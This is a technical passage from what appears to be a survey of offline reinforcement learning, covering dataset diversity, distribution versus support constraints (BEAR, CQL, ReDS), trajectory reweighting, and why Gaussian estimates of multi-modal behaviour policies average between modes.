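Behavioural entropy led on four of the five tasks, but the comparison favours it. Each entry is the best result over all logs, learners and random seeds. Behavioural entropy had logs for eight values of α, while Rényi entropy had five usable settings and RND had a single log. The best of more attempts tends to be higher even if the objectives are equally good. Some of the gaps are also small, such as 905 against 896 for walking. Someone who cannot test policies in the environment would not know which α to choose.

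The more robust finding may be that Rényi entropy was harder to tune than behavioural entropy. Its coverage was poor when its parameter was above 1, while the coverage from behavioural entropy changed smoothly with α. The best objective also depended on the learner. On Walker's walking task, Shannon data was competitive under TD3 but clearly behind under CQL and CRR. Collecting more data with the same objective did not always help. On both four-legged tasks, the larger Shannon log gave worse results than the smaller one.

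### Data for behavioural foundation models

A behavioural foundation model trains once on a reward-free log and then produces different behaviours depending on a short input vector. Forward-backward representations are one example. In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) used such models to find large collections of different behaviours instead of a single best policy.

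They sort behaviours into a 50-by-50 grid according to a description such as where a robot ends up or how often each foot touches the ground. Each cell keeps the behaviour with the highest fitness, which measures how well it does the task. The quality-diversity score, or QD-score, is the sum over the filled cells:

$$\text{QD} = \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{filled cells}} f_c$$

where *f*_c is the fitness of the behaviour in cell *c*. For a four-legged robot in a maze, Bendib and colleagues trained the model on random data, expert data and three mixtures of the two. The score fell steadily as expert data replaced random data. Even random data from only one corner of the maze gave a much better score than a search without a pretrained model.

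The QD-score sums fitness across cells, so it favours breadth. If each behaviour occupies its own cell, 50 behaviours with a fitness of 1 score 50, while 500 with a fitness of 0.3 score 150. In one of the maze tasks, fitness measures only how little energy the robot uses, so almost any new place it can reach adds to the score. The random data could therefore score higher without producing a better top policy, and the comparison of data mixtures reports only the QD-score.

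The search also makes errors in the model's value estimates less harmful than they are in offline learning, because it tests 200,000 candidate behaviours in the simulator and keeps those that work. Bendib and colleagues found that the QD-score levelled off early in training, while the model's ability to solve a task at the first attempt kept improving. They suggest that the model learns varied behaviour before its value estimates become precise. This may also explain why random data does well here, although OGBench's aimless "explore" logs gave poor results when the task was to reach a particular goal.

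Deliberately collecting varied behaviours did not produce better training data than RND did. When Bendib and colleagues trained a new model on data from their own search, it scored 5,654 on Walker, compared with 16,471 for a model trained on RND data. In the maze, the scores were 46 and 61, but the RND results varied too much between runs to show a clear difference. The researchers' explanation is that the search keeps refining good behaviours it has already found, while RND keeps looking for unfamiliar states.

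## Data whose variability differs from state to state

In experiments by Cetin and colleagues, methods that stay close to the logged behaviour did worse when the log contained more varied data, and larger networks recovered most of the loss. Staying close can also do harm that a larger network doesn't fix. If the operators steered almost at random, a policy that has to resemble theirs must also steer almost at random, even when their log contains enough information to find a good route. Kumar and colleagues made this argument in 2019, in the paper that named bootstrapping error, and proposed a support constraint, which limits which actions a policy may use but not their probabilities.

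### One limit for two different states

A distribution constraint often limits the relative entropy, or KL divergence, of the learned policy from the behaviour policy:

$$D(\pi,\beta)(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log_2\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}$$

Suppose the operators used ten headings equally often on the open part of the tabletop, where one heading is clearly the best. Beside the mug, they took a safe heading 99% of the time and a risky one 1% of the time. The table shows how much probability different rules allow on the best heading in the open and on the risky heading beside the mug.

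| Rule | Best heading, open table | Risky heading, beside the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence of at most 1 bit | 58% | 28% |
| Divergence of at most 3 bits | 97% | 60% |
| Only headings with β of at least 5% | 100% | 0% |

At 1 bit, the constraint is too tight on the open table and too loose beside the mug. Loosening it helps on the open table but increases the danger beside the mug. The policy will take the risky heading only if that heading's value is overestimated, which can easily happen with so few samples. The support constraint suits both states with a single threshold.

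Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a divergence limit ties the learned policy's return to that of the behaviour policy. If the divergence is at most 2ε (measured with natural logarithms), the return can exceed the behaviour policy's by at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where R_max is the largest reward. The result supports the argument but has little force at ordinary settings. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100, while a divergence of 1 bit gives a bound of nearly 12,000.

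### The trade-off behind the threshold

For any set Π of permitted policies, Kumar and colleagues bound the loss of Q-learning that takes its maximum only over Π. Apart from a constant factor, the bound is

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta\;+\;\frac{B(\Pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

Here δ̄ is the fitting error at the logged states, maximised over permitted policies. C(Π) is a concentrability coefficient for the states that permitted policies can reach. B(Π) is the suboptimality bias, the most value that a single backup can lose because Π excludes the best policy. Enlarging Π lowers the bias but raises the coefficient. If Π contains only the behaviour policy, C(Π) is 1, but the learner can't improve on that policy.

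A support constraint controls the trade-off with one number, ε. It permits every policy that avoids actions with β(*a*|*s*) below ε. Kumar and colleagues prove that the coefficient then satisfies

$$C(\Pi_\varepsilon)\;\le\;C(\beta)\left(1+\frac{\gamma\,(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-\gamma)\,f(\varepsilon)}\right)$$

where *f*(ε) is the smallest share of the data at any state that permitted policies can reach. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, with a rarest state that makes up 1% of the data, the factor in brackets is about 9,400. The bound is therefore a guide to the direction of the trade-off and no help in choosing ε.

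The argument for leaving action probabilities unconstrained also holds only if the fitting error is modest for every action in the support, including the less common ones. Kumar and colleagues consider this reasonable for very flexible networks. The training mismatch that Fujimoto and colleagues described is a reason to doubt it, because a network can fit rare state-action pairs badly with almost no increase in training loss.

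### BEAR

Kumar and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction). It is an actor-critic method with several Q-functions, whose actor maximises the lowest of their estimates under a constraint. The constraint uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares a sample of actions *x* from the behaviour policy with a sample of actions *y* from the learned one:

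$$\text{MMD}^2=\operatorname{avg}\,k(x,x')\;-\;2\,\operatorname{avg}\,k(x,y)\;+\;\operatorname{avg}\,k(y,y')$$

Each average is over all pairs of sampled actions. The kernel *k* measures how similar two actions are, from 1 when they are identical towards 0 as they move apart. The discrepancy is small when actions from the two policies are about as similar as actions from the same policy.

With unlimited samples, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so limiting it would be a distribution constraint. BEAR relies on MMD behaving differently with few samples. In simulations with up to about ten samples, the MMD between a bell-shaped distribution and a uniform one over the same range was slightly lower than between the bell-shaped distribution and itself. A policy can therefore change its probabilities within the support without raising MMD much. Four or five samples worked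 somewhat better than ten, as expected from this explanation, though the difference was small. BEAR requires the average MMD over logged states to stay below 0.05, which is separate from the probability threshold ε in the theory.

The experiments used logs of a million transitions from simulated robots, with five random seeds.

| Log | BEAR | BCQ | TD3 (no constraint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | consistently above the log's average return | poor | often good |
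| Partly trained policy | best by a large margin | close to behaviour cloning | well below BEAR |
| Near-optimal policy | matched the log's return | good | failed |

BEAR was the only one of these methods to learn from all three kinds of log. The results on random data fit the argument well, since the version of BCQ tested proposes actions that resemble the logged ones.

Kumar and colleagues also replaced MMD with a KL constraint inside BEAR. On data from the partly trained policy, the KL version did worse for Hopper and Walker, although it sometimes learned faster for HalfCheetah. The KL version often failed because its Q-values diverged, the usual symptom of too weak a constraint, so the comparison doesn't cleanly show that KL is too restrictive. MMD still performed better after extensive tuning had made the KL version stable. BEAR's performance sometimes declined in long training runs.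 Kumar and colleagues also suspected that constraints on actions could be too conservative for logs from mixtures of policies.

### Narrow halls and wide rooms

The actions in real logs are rarely equally random in every state. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a motorway in very different ways. In *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) call a dataset heteroskedastic when its actions vary much more in some states than in others.

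The first example is a maze of 24 by 16 cells, where the only reward comes from reaching the goal. In the narrow halls, the behaviour policy always moves towards the goal. In the wide rooms, its moves are partly random, but 80% of the time it chooses the direction away from the exit. The data covers the rooms evenly, so it includes the right moves, but only as a minority. A good policy must copy the data in the halls, where a wrong move hits a wall, and depart from it in the rooms.

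Two standard methods, CQL and AWR, never reached the goal, even though Singh and colleagues tuned both by testing policies in the maze. With strong constraints, the policies copied the aimless movement in the rooms, and with weaker constraints, they hit the walls in the halls. ReDS, a modified version of CQL, succeeded 80% of the time.

CQL has no explicit distribution constraint, but its penalty acts like one. In a table of values, one round of training gives

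$$Q(s,a)=\mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q(s,a)-\alpha\left[\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}-1\right]$$

where 𝒯^π Q is the ordinary target when the policy π chooses the next action. CQL lowers the value of any action that the policy takes more often than the log does, and raises the value of any action it takes less often. Suppose that in a room the log moves away from the exit 80% of the time and towards it 5% of the time, and that the policy would like to move towards the exit 95% of the time. The density ratio for the right move is 19, so CQL subtracts 18α from its value. The ratio for the wrong move is close to zero, so CQL adds almost α to its value. The weight α is the same in every state, so lowering it to free the policy in the rooms also weakens the protection in the halls.

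### Measuring the problem

Singh and colleagues define differential concentrability to measure how unevenly a policy departs from the logged behaviour:

$$C^{\pi}_{\text{diff}}=\mathbb{E}_{s_1,s_2\sim d^\pi}\left[\left(\sqrt{\frac{D(\pi,\beta)(s_1)}{d^D(s_1)}}-\sqrt{\frac{D(\pi,\beta)(s_2)}{d^D(s_2)}}\right)^2\right]$$

The states *s*₁ and *s*₂ are independent draws from those the policy visits. Suppose a log covers 100 states equally, and the policy spends half its time in rooms with a divergence of 3 and half in halls with a divergence of 0. The two square roots are then 17.3 and 0. Half of all pairs combine a room with a hall, so the coefficient is 150. If the divergence were 1.5 everywhere, the average divergence would be the same but the coefficient would be 0. A policy can therefore differ greatly from the log and still have a low differential concentrability if it differs by the same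 amount everywhere.

Their theorem limits how much a distribution-constrained method can improve on the behaviour policy. Fix a tolerance ζ for how much worse than the behaviour policy the result may be. With high probability, the improvement is at most *h*(α)/(1 − γ)², where *h* falls as the constraint weight α rises, and α has to satisfy

$$\frac{c\,\sqrt{\log(|S||A|/\delta)}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\frac{\sqrt{C_{\text{diff}}}}{|D|}\;-\;\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi_\alpha,\beta)(s)\big]\;\le\;\zeta$$

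Here *c* is a constant, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |D| is the number of transitions, δ is the accepted probability of failure, and π_α is the policy learned with weight α. The first term measures the risk from limited data. When C_diff is large, meeting the tolerance requires a larger α, which lowers the ceiling on improvement. This holds even if α is chosen optimally. However, the first term shrinks as the log grows, so the theorem describes a problem caused by limited data.

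### ReDS

ReDS stands for reweighting distribution constraints to support. It leaves most of CQL unchanged and adds a second policy, ρ, which looks for actions that are common in the log but have poor estimated values:

$$\rho(a|s)\;\propto\;\beta(a|s)\,e^{-A(s,a)/\tau}$$

A(*s*,*a*) is the advantage, the amount by which an action's value exceeds the average in its state, and τ sets how strongly ρ favours bad actions. Ordinary advantage-weighted cloning uses the same formula with a plus sign. ReDS trains ρ by weighted cloning on the log, so it needs no separate estimate of β. It then lowers Q-values under an equal mixture of π and ρ, where CQL lowers them under π alone. One round of training gives

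$$Q(s,a)=\mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q(s,a)-\alpha\left[\frac12\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}+\frac{\rho(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}\right)-1\right]$$

If ρ almost always picks the wrong move in the room, ReDS reduces the penalty on the right move from 18α to 8.5α and the bonus for the wrong one from almost α to about 0.4α. Halving α in ordinary CQL would have nearly the same effect in that state. The two methods differ beside the mug, where we can suppose that the policy takes the risky heading 4% of the time and that it makes up 1% of logged actions. CQL subtracts 3α from the heading's value, and halving α would reduce this to 1.5α. ReDS subtracts 26α if the heading's estimated value is already so low that ρ picks it half the time, but only α if its value is overestimated and ρ almost never picks it. ReDS is thus a softened distribution constraint that approximates a support constraint, and it depends on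 reasonable value estimates for logged actions.

Singh and colleagues built heteroskedastic logs for the four-legged robot in AntMaze. What differs between regions is the amount of noise in the "noisy" logs and the preferred routes in the "biased" logs. They also built logs for robot-arm tasks with camera images, in which the arm grasps objects consistently but places them erratically. To measure heteroskedasticity in practice, they trained a policy with CQL and took the standard deviation, across states, of its divergence from the behaviour policy. The scores are success rates in per cent.

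| Task | Standard deviation of divergence | CQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noisy | 18 | 55 | 73 |
| Large maze, noisy | 18 | 42 | 53 |
| Medium maze, biased | 9 | 73 | 74 |
| Large maze, biased | 9 | 50 | 45 |
| Pick and place | 48.7 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Bin sorting, easy | 7.9 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Bin sorting, hard | 59.6 | 6.1 | 23.1 |

ReDS gained most where the measure was highest and little or nothing elsewhere, which supports the explanation better than a higher average would. It also beat CQL in aggregate on ten Atari games, using logs from two or five policies that agreed in some states and differed in others. The maze results come from three random seeds, and for both the maze and robot-arm tasks, Singh and colleagues picked the best checkpoint by testing in the environment. IQL scored between 39% and 48% on the four maze logs. BEAR and EDAC, which Singh and colleagues describe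 as earlier support-constraint methods, scored zero on all four, so a support constraint is not enough without a workable way to impose it.

### Why distribution constraints had looked adequate

In 2019, Wu and colleagues concluded from benchmark results that support constraints were unnecessary, since well-tuned distribution constraints did just as well. Singh and colleagues attribute this result to the benchmarks, in which the variability of actions differs little between states. On two of the standard D4RL logs for AntMaze, the standard deviation of the divergence was only 2. Many other D4RL logs come from agents trained with soft actor-critic, which keeps the randomness of actions at a similar level in all states. Even in a mixture of data from two such agents, this randomness varies little between states. When differential concentrability is low, their theorem gives no reason to expect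 a distribution constraint to fail.

ReDS accordingly made less difference on D4RL. Its scores on six locomotion logs totalled 550, compared with 524 for CQL and 501 for IQL, and Singh and colleagues describe this as similar performance. Their explanation is plausible, but they report direct measurements only for the AntMaze logs. The measure also depends on a policy trained with CQL, which may stay too close to the data to show how far a better policy would have to depart from it.

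### A few good trajectories among many poor ones

A log can also constrain a learner too much if most of its contributors performed poorly. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* included logs of this kind, and *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported that CQL struggled when the data was mostly poor with a small share of good data.

Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, left the constraint alone and changed the data it refers to. They sample trajectory *i*, with return G_i, in proportion to a weight:

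$$w_i\;\propto\;e^{G_i/\alpha}$$

The returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is a temperature (not CQL's weight). Suppose 5% of equally long trajectories have a return of 1 and the rest have 0. At α = 0.2, those with a return of 1 make up 89% of the training samples. Any offline method is then in effect learning from data collected by a much better behaviour policy, so staying close to that policy does less harm.

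Hong and colleagues use the positive-sided variance of the returns to predict when reweighting will help. This is the average squared distance from the mean, with trajectories below the mean counted as zero. If a share *p* of trajectories has a return of 1 and the rest have 0, the positive-sided variance equals *p*(1 − *p*)², which is highest when *p* is one third. At similar average returns, reweighting helped more when this variance was higher.

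One set of experiments, on four simulated robots, mixed random trajectories with 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% from a better policy. Reweighting improved CQL, IQL, TD3+BC and behaviour cloning at every ratio. With 5 to 10% good trajectories, the methods performed as well as they had on pure expert data. Keeping only the best 10% of trajectories failed when just 1% were good, because most of those kept were still random. On 30 regular D4RL logs, reweighting made little difference. The percentage of good trajectories can understate the amount of good data, because successful episodes often last longer. In a robot log from *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), high-return episodes were a small fraction of the total but supplied about 30% of the time steps.

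The theory assumes a deterministic environment, because weighting by return in a random one also favours trajectories that were merely lucky. Suppose half the trajectories choose a safe action with a return of 0.5, and half choose a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.2, the gamble makes up 56% of the reweighted data and appears to succeed 94% of the time. Reweighting still helped CQL in some control tasks with random transitions, so moderate randomness does not necessarily make it ineffective. A trajectory can also have a high return because it started in a favourable state, so Hong and colleagues offer a second version that subtracts the starting state's expected return from the trajectory's return.

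In a follow-up, *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found this correction too weak. When trajectories began in many places and had different lengths, estimates of the expected return became unreliable, and trajectory weights lost much of their advantage. The researchers instead learn a weight *w*(*s*,*a*) for each transition by maximising the reweighted average reward, subject to the condition that the weight flowing into each state matches the weight flowing out. This condition ensures that the weights describe behaviour that could occur. A penalty keeps the reweighted data from concentrating on a few transitions.

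Transition weights improved on uniform sampling across 72 imbalanced logs. They were clearly better than trajectory weights when the starting states varied. When the starting states were similar and the logs were full-sized, transition weights alone did not beat trajectory weights, and combining the two worked best. The method has no theoretical guarantee, which Hong and colleagues attribute to the lack of a general theory of how leading offline algorithms depend on imbalanced data. Later work has the same aim. *Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum Learning-Based Trajectory Valuation* (2025) scores transitions by their relevance to a small set of good data, then trains on the most valuable trajectories first.

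Trajectory weights do not solve the problem of the halls and rooms. If Ana is quick before the mug and slow after it, and Ben is the opposite, all their trajectories have about the same return. The weights therefore leave the log nearly unchanged, although each operator is clearly better in half of the states. A constraint that adapts to the state could still favour Ana's moves before the mug and Ben's after it.

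### Nearly deterministic logs from many policies

Wang, Forbes and colleagues (2026), in *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets*, combined two difficulties, deterministic behaviour policies and logs that each mixed two, four or ten policies of different skill. The table gives normalised scores for some of the logs. OptiDICE estimates how often a better policy would visit each logged state-action pair, relative to how often the pair appears in the log, and uses these ratios as weights when cloning the logged actions. Flex-Q and Flex-DICE are Wang and colleagues' variants of IQL and OptiDICE.

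| Log | CQL | TD3+BC | IQL | Flex-Q | OptiDICE | Flex-DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2 policies | 35 | 24 | 101 | 106 | 45 | 41 |
| Hopper, 10 policies | 20 | 37 | 64 | 69 | 90 | 95 |
| Walker, 2 policies | 4 | 17 | 86 | 88 | 131 | 130 |
| Walker, 10 policies | 83 | 90 | 101 | 102 | 80 | 86 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 policies | 4 | 19 | 45 | 43 | 13 | 40 |
| HalfCheetah, 10 policies | 16 | 73 | 78 | 80 | 81 | 79 |

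CQL and TD3+BC, whose learned policies may propose unlogged actions during training, did particularly badly on the logs from two deterministic policies, which contain very few different actions per state. No method was best in every case. Going from two policies to ten on Hopper lowered IQL's score by 37 points but doubled OptiDICE's. The skill of the contributing policies also differs between logs, so the number of policies alone may not explain these changes.

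SACo, the average return and the positive-sided variance do not reliably indicate such differences. Wang and colleagues found that the values of these measures overlapped heavily even between settings where algorithms performed very differently.

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose changes the shape of the constraint. Let ζ be the ratio of the learned policy's occupancy to the data distribution at a state-action pair. An f-divergence averages a convex function of this ratio over the log:

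$$D_f=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^D}\big[f(\zeta(s,a))\big]$$

The function is zero at ζ = 1 and rises on both sides. Relative entropy is one example. The flexible version joins two such functions at a threshold *b* and gives each its own weight:

$$f(\zeta)=\begin{cases}w_-\,f_-(\zeta) & \text{if } \zeta<b\\ w_+\,f_+(\zeta) & \text{if } \zeta\ge b\end{cases}$$

A linear correction makes the two pieces meet smoothly. The penalty for using a logged action less often can then differ from the penalty for using it more often.

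For each batch of logged actions, training computes the cosine similarity *c* between the actions' probabilities under a cloned policy and the exponentials of their estimated advantages. It then sets the weights to *w*₊ = 1/*c* and *w*₋ = 1/(1 − *c*), which gives 1.25 and 5 at *c* = 0.8, and 2.5 and 1.7 at *c* = 0.4. The penalty for exceeding the log's frequencies, *w*₊, therefore rises when the advantages disagree with the logged behaviour. This is prudent if the disagreement comes from errors in the value estimates. In a log dominated by poor contributors, however, it tightens the constraint when the policy ought to depart from the majority. The weights are also the same in all states, so the method adapts to the log as a whole and not to halls and rooms separately.

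On 22 logs, including four from D4RL, Flex-DICE beat OptiDICE by more than five points on twelve and never fell more than five points below it. Flex-Q improved less on IQL, beating it by more than five points on four logs, by 26 on one of them, and staying within about five points on the others. All four methods scored below 4 on hammering with a simulated hand. Flex-DICE scored between 72 and 101 on Hopper with four policies, depending on the choice of *f*₋ and *f*₊. The same pair was best for Flex-DICE on Hopper and Walker, but the pair that worked best for Flex-Q on Hopper made its training diverge on Walker.

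### Estimating the support

A support constraint requires knowing which actions are in the support. Mao and colleagues argue that this takes an accurate model of the behaviour policy, and that such a model is hard to fit when actions have many dimensions and the data has several modes. BEAR also needs a model, because a log rarely contains several actions for exactly the same state, so it draws its comparison samples from a Gaussian fitted to the logged actions. Relying on this Gaussian may have contributed to BEAR's zero scores on the heteroskedastic mazes, though Singh and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

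Choosing the threshold is also difficult. A minimum of 5% worked in the example with ten headings, but if the operators had used 25 headings equally often, each would have had a probability of 4% and the rule would have excluded them all. With continuous actions, the threshold applies to a density, whose value depends on the units. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses an explicit density threshold, and trains the policy to put as much probability as possible on actions above it. This leaves the policy unconstrained among supported actions, but only if the density estimate identifies those actions correctly.

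Other methods avoid drawing a boundary. *PIQL* (2025) relies on weighted cloning, which multiplies each action's probability by a positive number, so an action with probability zero stays at zero. Repeating the step can move a policy far from the logged behaviour without leaving its support. Suppose the behaviour is uniform over ten actions, and each round multiplies the best action's weight by *e* relative to the others. That action's probability rises from 10% to 23% after one round and to 94% after five. This argument is exact when the policy is a table of probabilities, but a neural network may spread some probability to unlogged actions each time it fits the weighted data.

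*ReFORM* (2026) first fits a flow model, a generative network that turns random noise into actions resembling the logged ones. Reinforcement learning then changes only the noise that goes into the model, keeping it within its original bounds. This guarantees that every action is one the fitted model could already have produced, but the model's support (the set of actions it can produce) may differ from that of the data.

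Mao and colleagues' neighbourhood constraint needs no behaviour model. It allows any action within a set distance of a logged one. They also adapt the distance to each logged action, multiplying it by a factor that falls exponentially with the action's advantage, so the learner searches widely around poor actions and stays close to good ones. They prove that, with enough samples in a single state, these neighbourhoods approximate the true support. The number of samples required grows quickly with the number of action dimensions. For a robot with six motors, halving the distance takes at least 64 times as many. Exact states rarely recur, so in practice the method depends on the network generalising between similar states. In their comparison, it achieved the best overall scores on standard locomotion and AntMaze logs, and it also did well with noisy or limited data.

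The choice between the constraints need not be all or nothing. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, derive a family of policies that connects them:

$$\pi(a|s)\;\propto\;e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}\,\beta(a|s)^{\kappa}$$

The exponent κ sets the weight given to the logged probabilities, and τ is a temperature. At κ = 1 the formula is the solution for a KL constraint, and for very large κ it approaches cloning. At κ = 0 the logged probabilities drop out, and the policy stays within the support only because it is trained on logged actions. In the room example, the logged probabilities are 5% for the move towards the exit and 80% for the move away from it. If the value of the move towards the exit is higher by 2τ, and only these two moves are considered, the policy chooses it 88% of the time at κ = 0, 32% at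 κ = 1 and 3% at κ = 2.

Training adjusts κ automatically until the policy's actions have a required average log-probability under β. Han and colleagues average over the logged states because a separate condition for each state would be impractical. A single κ must therefore still work for both the halls and the rooms. The calculation also requires β(*a*|*s*), which they estimate by fitting a policy to the log with maximum likelihood.

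## Why estimating a multi-modal behaviour policy fails

Many constraints on a learned policy require an estimate of β(*a*|*s*), and the usual estimate is a Gaussian, which has a single peak in each state. If the logged actions in a state form two clusters, the best-fitting Gaussian can have its peak between them, at an action that nobody took. A method that uses this estimate to keep the learned policy close to the data may then push the policy toward that action instead.

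### What counts as a mode

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, define multi-modality for one state at a time. The actions that the logged policy may take in state *s* must fall into K(*s*) sets with empty space between them:

$$\operatorname{supp}\beta(\cdot|s)\subseteq\bigcup_{k=1}^{K(s)}C_k(s),\qquad \min_{k\neq k'}\operatorname{dist}\big(C_k(s),C_{k'}(s)\big)>0$$

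Here "supp" stands for the support, and each set C_k(*s*) is one mode. A state is multi-modal if it has at least two modes. In front of the mug, one mode contains the headings that pass on the left and another contains those that pass on the right.

Gaussian noise gives every action some probability, so a noisy log has no strictly empty gap. In practice, we ignore negligible probabilities and look for a deep dip between peaks. Two equally common clusters with the same standard deviation σ merge into one peak unless their centres are more than 2σ apart.

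Neither variance nor entropy measures this property, as the table shows for a single continuous action. (The entropy of a continuous action can be negative, and only differences matter.)

| Distribution of the action | Standard deviation | Entropy | Modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half near −1, half near 1, each with standard deviation 0.1 | 1.005 | −0.27 bits | 2 |
| Even between −1 and 1 | 0.58 | 1 bit | 1 |
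| One Gaussian around 0 | 1.005 | 2.05 bits | 1 |

The two clusters have the same standard deviation as the Gaussian but the lowest entropy of the three. Moving them from ±1 to ±2 would roughly quadruple the variance and leave the entropy almost unchanged.

Actions can also vary across states without being multi-modal in any one state. An operator who always passes the mug on the left and a bottle on the right produces two clusters in the log as a whole, but only one in each state. Plots of logged actions may not separate these two kinds of diversity. *Robust Bandwidth Estimation for Real-Time Communication with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plots the outputs of several policies that estimate the network capacity available to a call. The distributions differ between policies, and even a single policy's outputs do not follow one Gaussian. That may be because network conditions varied,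 so the plots do not establish that a policy has several modes under the same conditions.

### Where modes come from

Several modes can come from several operators, as with Ana and Ben at the mug, or from a single operator pursuing different goals that the log does not record. Some tasks also have several good solutions. For example, a robot arm can reach the same point with quite different joint angles (Datres et al.). The average of two such sets of angles may not reach the point.

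*AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes the behaviour policy of a replay buffer as a mixture of all past policies, so replay data can have several modes, like data from several operators.

Hidden context is more troublesome. Suppose a second robot sometimes works on the left of the table and sometimes on the right, and Ana always passes on the free side. If the log omits the second robot, her actions look like a choice between two good modes, although only one is safe at any moment. Even a perfect estimate of β would not show which side is safe.

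The number of modes also depends on how far ahead a model predicts. Many robot policies output a short sequence of future actions, and two routes may begin with almost the same move. In a tissue-grasping dataset with two strategies, Datres and colleagues estimated an average of 1.5 modes for sequences of 10 actions and 2.3 for sequences of 30.

### Fitting one Gaussian to two modes

Let the action be a sideways command at the spot in front of the mug, where −1 passes on the left, 1 passes on the right and 0 hits the mug. Half the logged commands lie near −1 and half near 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The maximum-likelihood Gaussian has the mean and variance of the data:

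$$\mu=\tfrac12(-1)+\tfrac12(1)=0,\qquad \sigma^2=0.1^2+1^2=1.01$$

Its standard deviation is therefore 1.005. Its density at 0 is e^(1/2.02) times its density at either mode, so it makes hitting the mug about 1.6 times as likely as passing on a given side. In the true distribution, a command of 0 is ten standard deviations from either cluster, and its density is less than 10^−21 of the density at a mode.

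Only 29% of samples from the fitted Gaussian fall within three cluster standard deviations (0.3) of a mode. Another 51% fall in the gap between the clusters, and 20% fall beyond their outer edges. These figures assume an unlimited log, so more data would not help. An uneven log would not help much. If Ana's left passes made up three quarters of the data, the mean would be −0.5, still five cluster standard deviations from the nearest mode.

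In *ABC*, Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues (2022) ran almost the same example, rewarding actions near −1 or 1. Behaviour cloning with a Gaussian produced −0.07, which earns practically nothing. They then built a navigation task with targets in two corners and a forbidden square between them. Cloning scored 758 when trained on data for one target and 779 on data for the other, but 0.22 when trained on both datasets. The combined log contained twice as many trajectories and all of them were good, so neither a lack of data nor poor demonstrations explains the failure.

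Hudson and colleagues also showed that averaging can do harm when the data has only one mode. They combined 200 expert Hopper trajectories with 100 from a random policy. The random actions leave the peak at the expert's action but pull the mean away from it. For example, if a third of the commands in some state are random with mean 0 and the expert's command is 0.9, the average is 0.6. Cloning scored 631 on the expert data and 10 on the combined data. Their own method, which seeks a peak instead of the mean, scored 527 on the combined data.

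### Why maximum likelihood averages modes

Fitting a distribution q to the data distribution β by maximum likelihood is equivalent to minimising the relative entropy D(β‖q), which is the average of log(β/q) over logged actions. This average becomes very large if q gives almost no probability to an action in the log. The reverse divergence, D(q‖β), averages log(q/β) over samples from q, so it penalises q for giving probability to actions that are not in the log.

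The table compares two ways of fitting the example.

| Fitted Gaussian | D(β‖q), maximum likelihood | D(q‖β), reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1.005 | 2.3 bits | 26 bits |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.1 | 143 bits | 1 bit |

A narrow Gaussian on the right-hand mode puts every left pass 20 standard deviations from its mean, so maximum likelihood favours a wide Gaussian that covers both modes. The reverse KL divergence favours the narrow one, because ignoring the left mode adds only 1 bit, while the wide Gaussian is penalised heavily for its samples in the gap between the modes.

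The reverse divergence is used less often to fit a log because it is harder to compute. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that maximum likelihood needs only a training dataset. The reverse divergence also requires the density of β at the model's own samples, which is what the fit is supposed to provide. *GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes these in-between actions to the reverse divergence, but the calculation shows that maximum likelihood causes them.

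Training with the reverse direction of the divergence is not guaranteed to find a mode. *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related failure in online learning, where a Gaussian policy that starts with mean zero keeps that mean while its variance shrinks. The simple contrast between the two directions also assumes a fixed target distribution. When the divergence is a penalty during reinforcement learning, the rewards and the penalty's strength change the policy's target distribution. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* therefore warns against inferring the result from the direction alone.

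In *A Behavior Regularized Implicit Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) varied the objective and the type of model. Their toy log consists of eight Gaussian clusters, with the horizontal coordinate as the state and the vertical one as the action.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) | covers the clusters but fills the space between them |
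| Adversarial training, Gaussian policy | fills less of the gaps but misses some clusters |
| Adversarial training, flexible policy | captures the clusters much better |

A CVAE maps a state and a random code to an action, so in principle it can represent several modes, but its likelihood-based objective still made it cover the gaps between them. Adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to distinguish generated actions from logged ones, reduced this problem, but a single Gaussian could not represent every cluster. Both the objective and the model family therefore matter. However, the comparison is visual, and half of the test states came from a uniform distribution, so some of the actions in the gaps may occur at states where the log provides little guidance.

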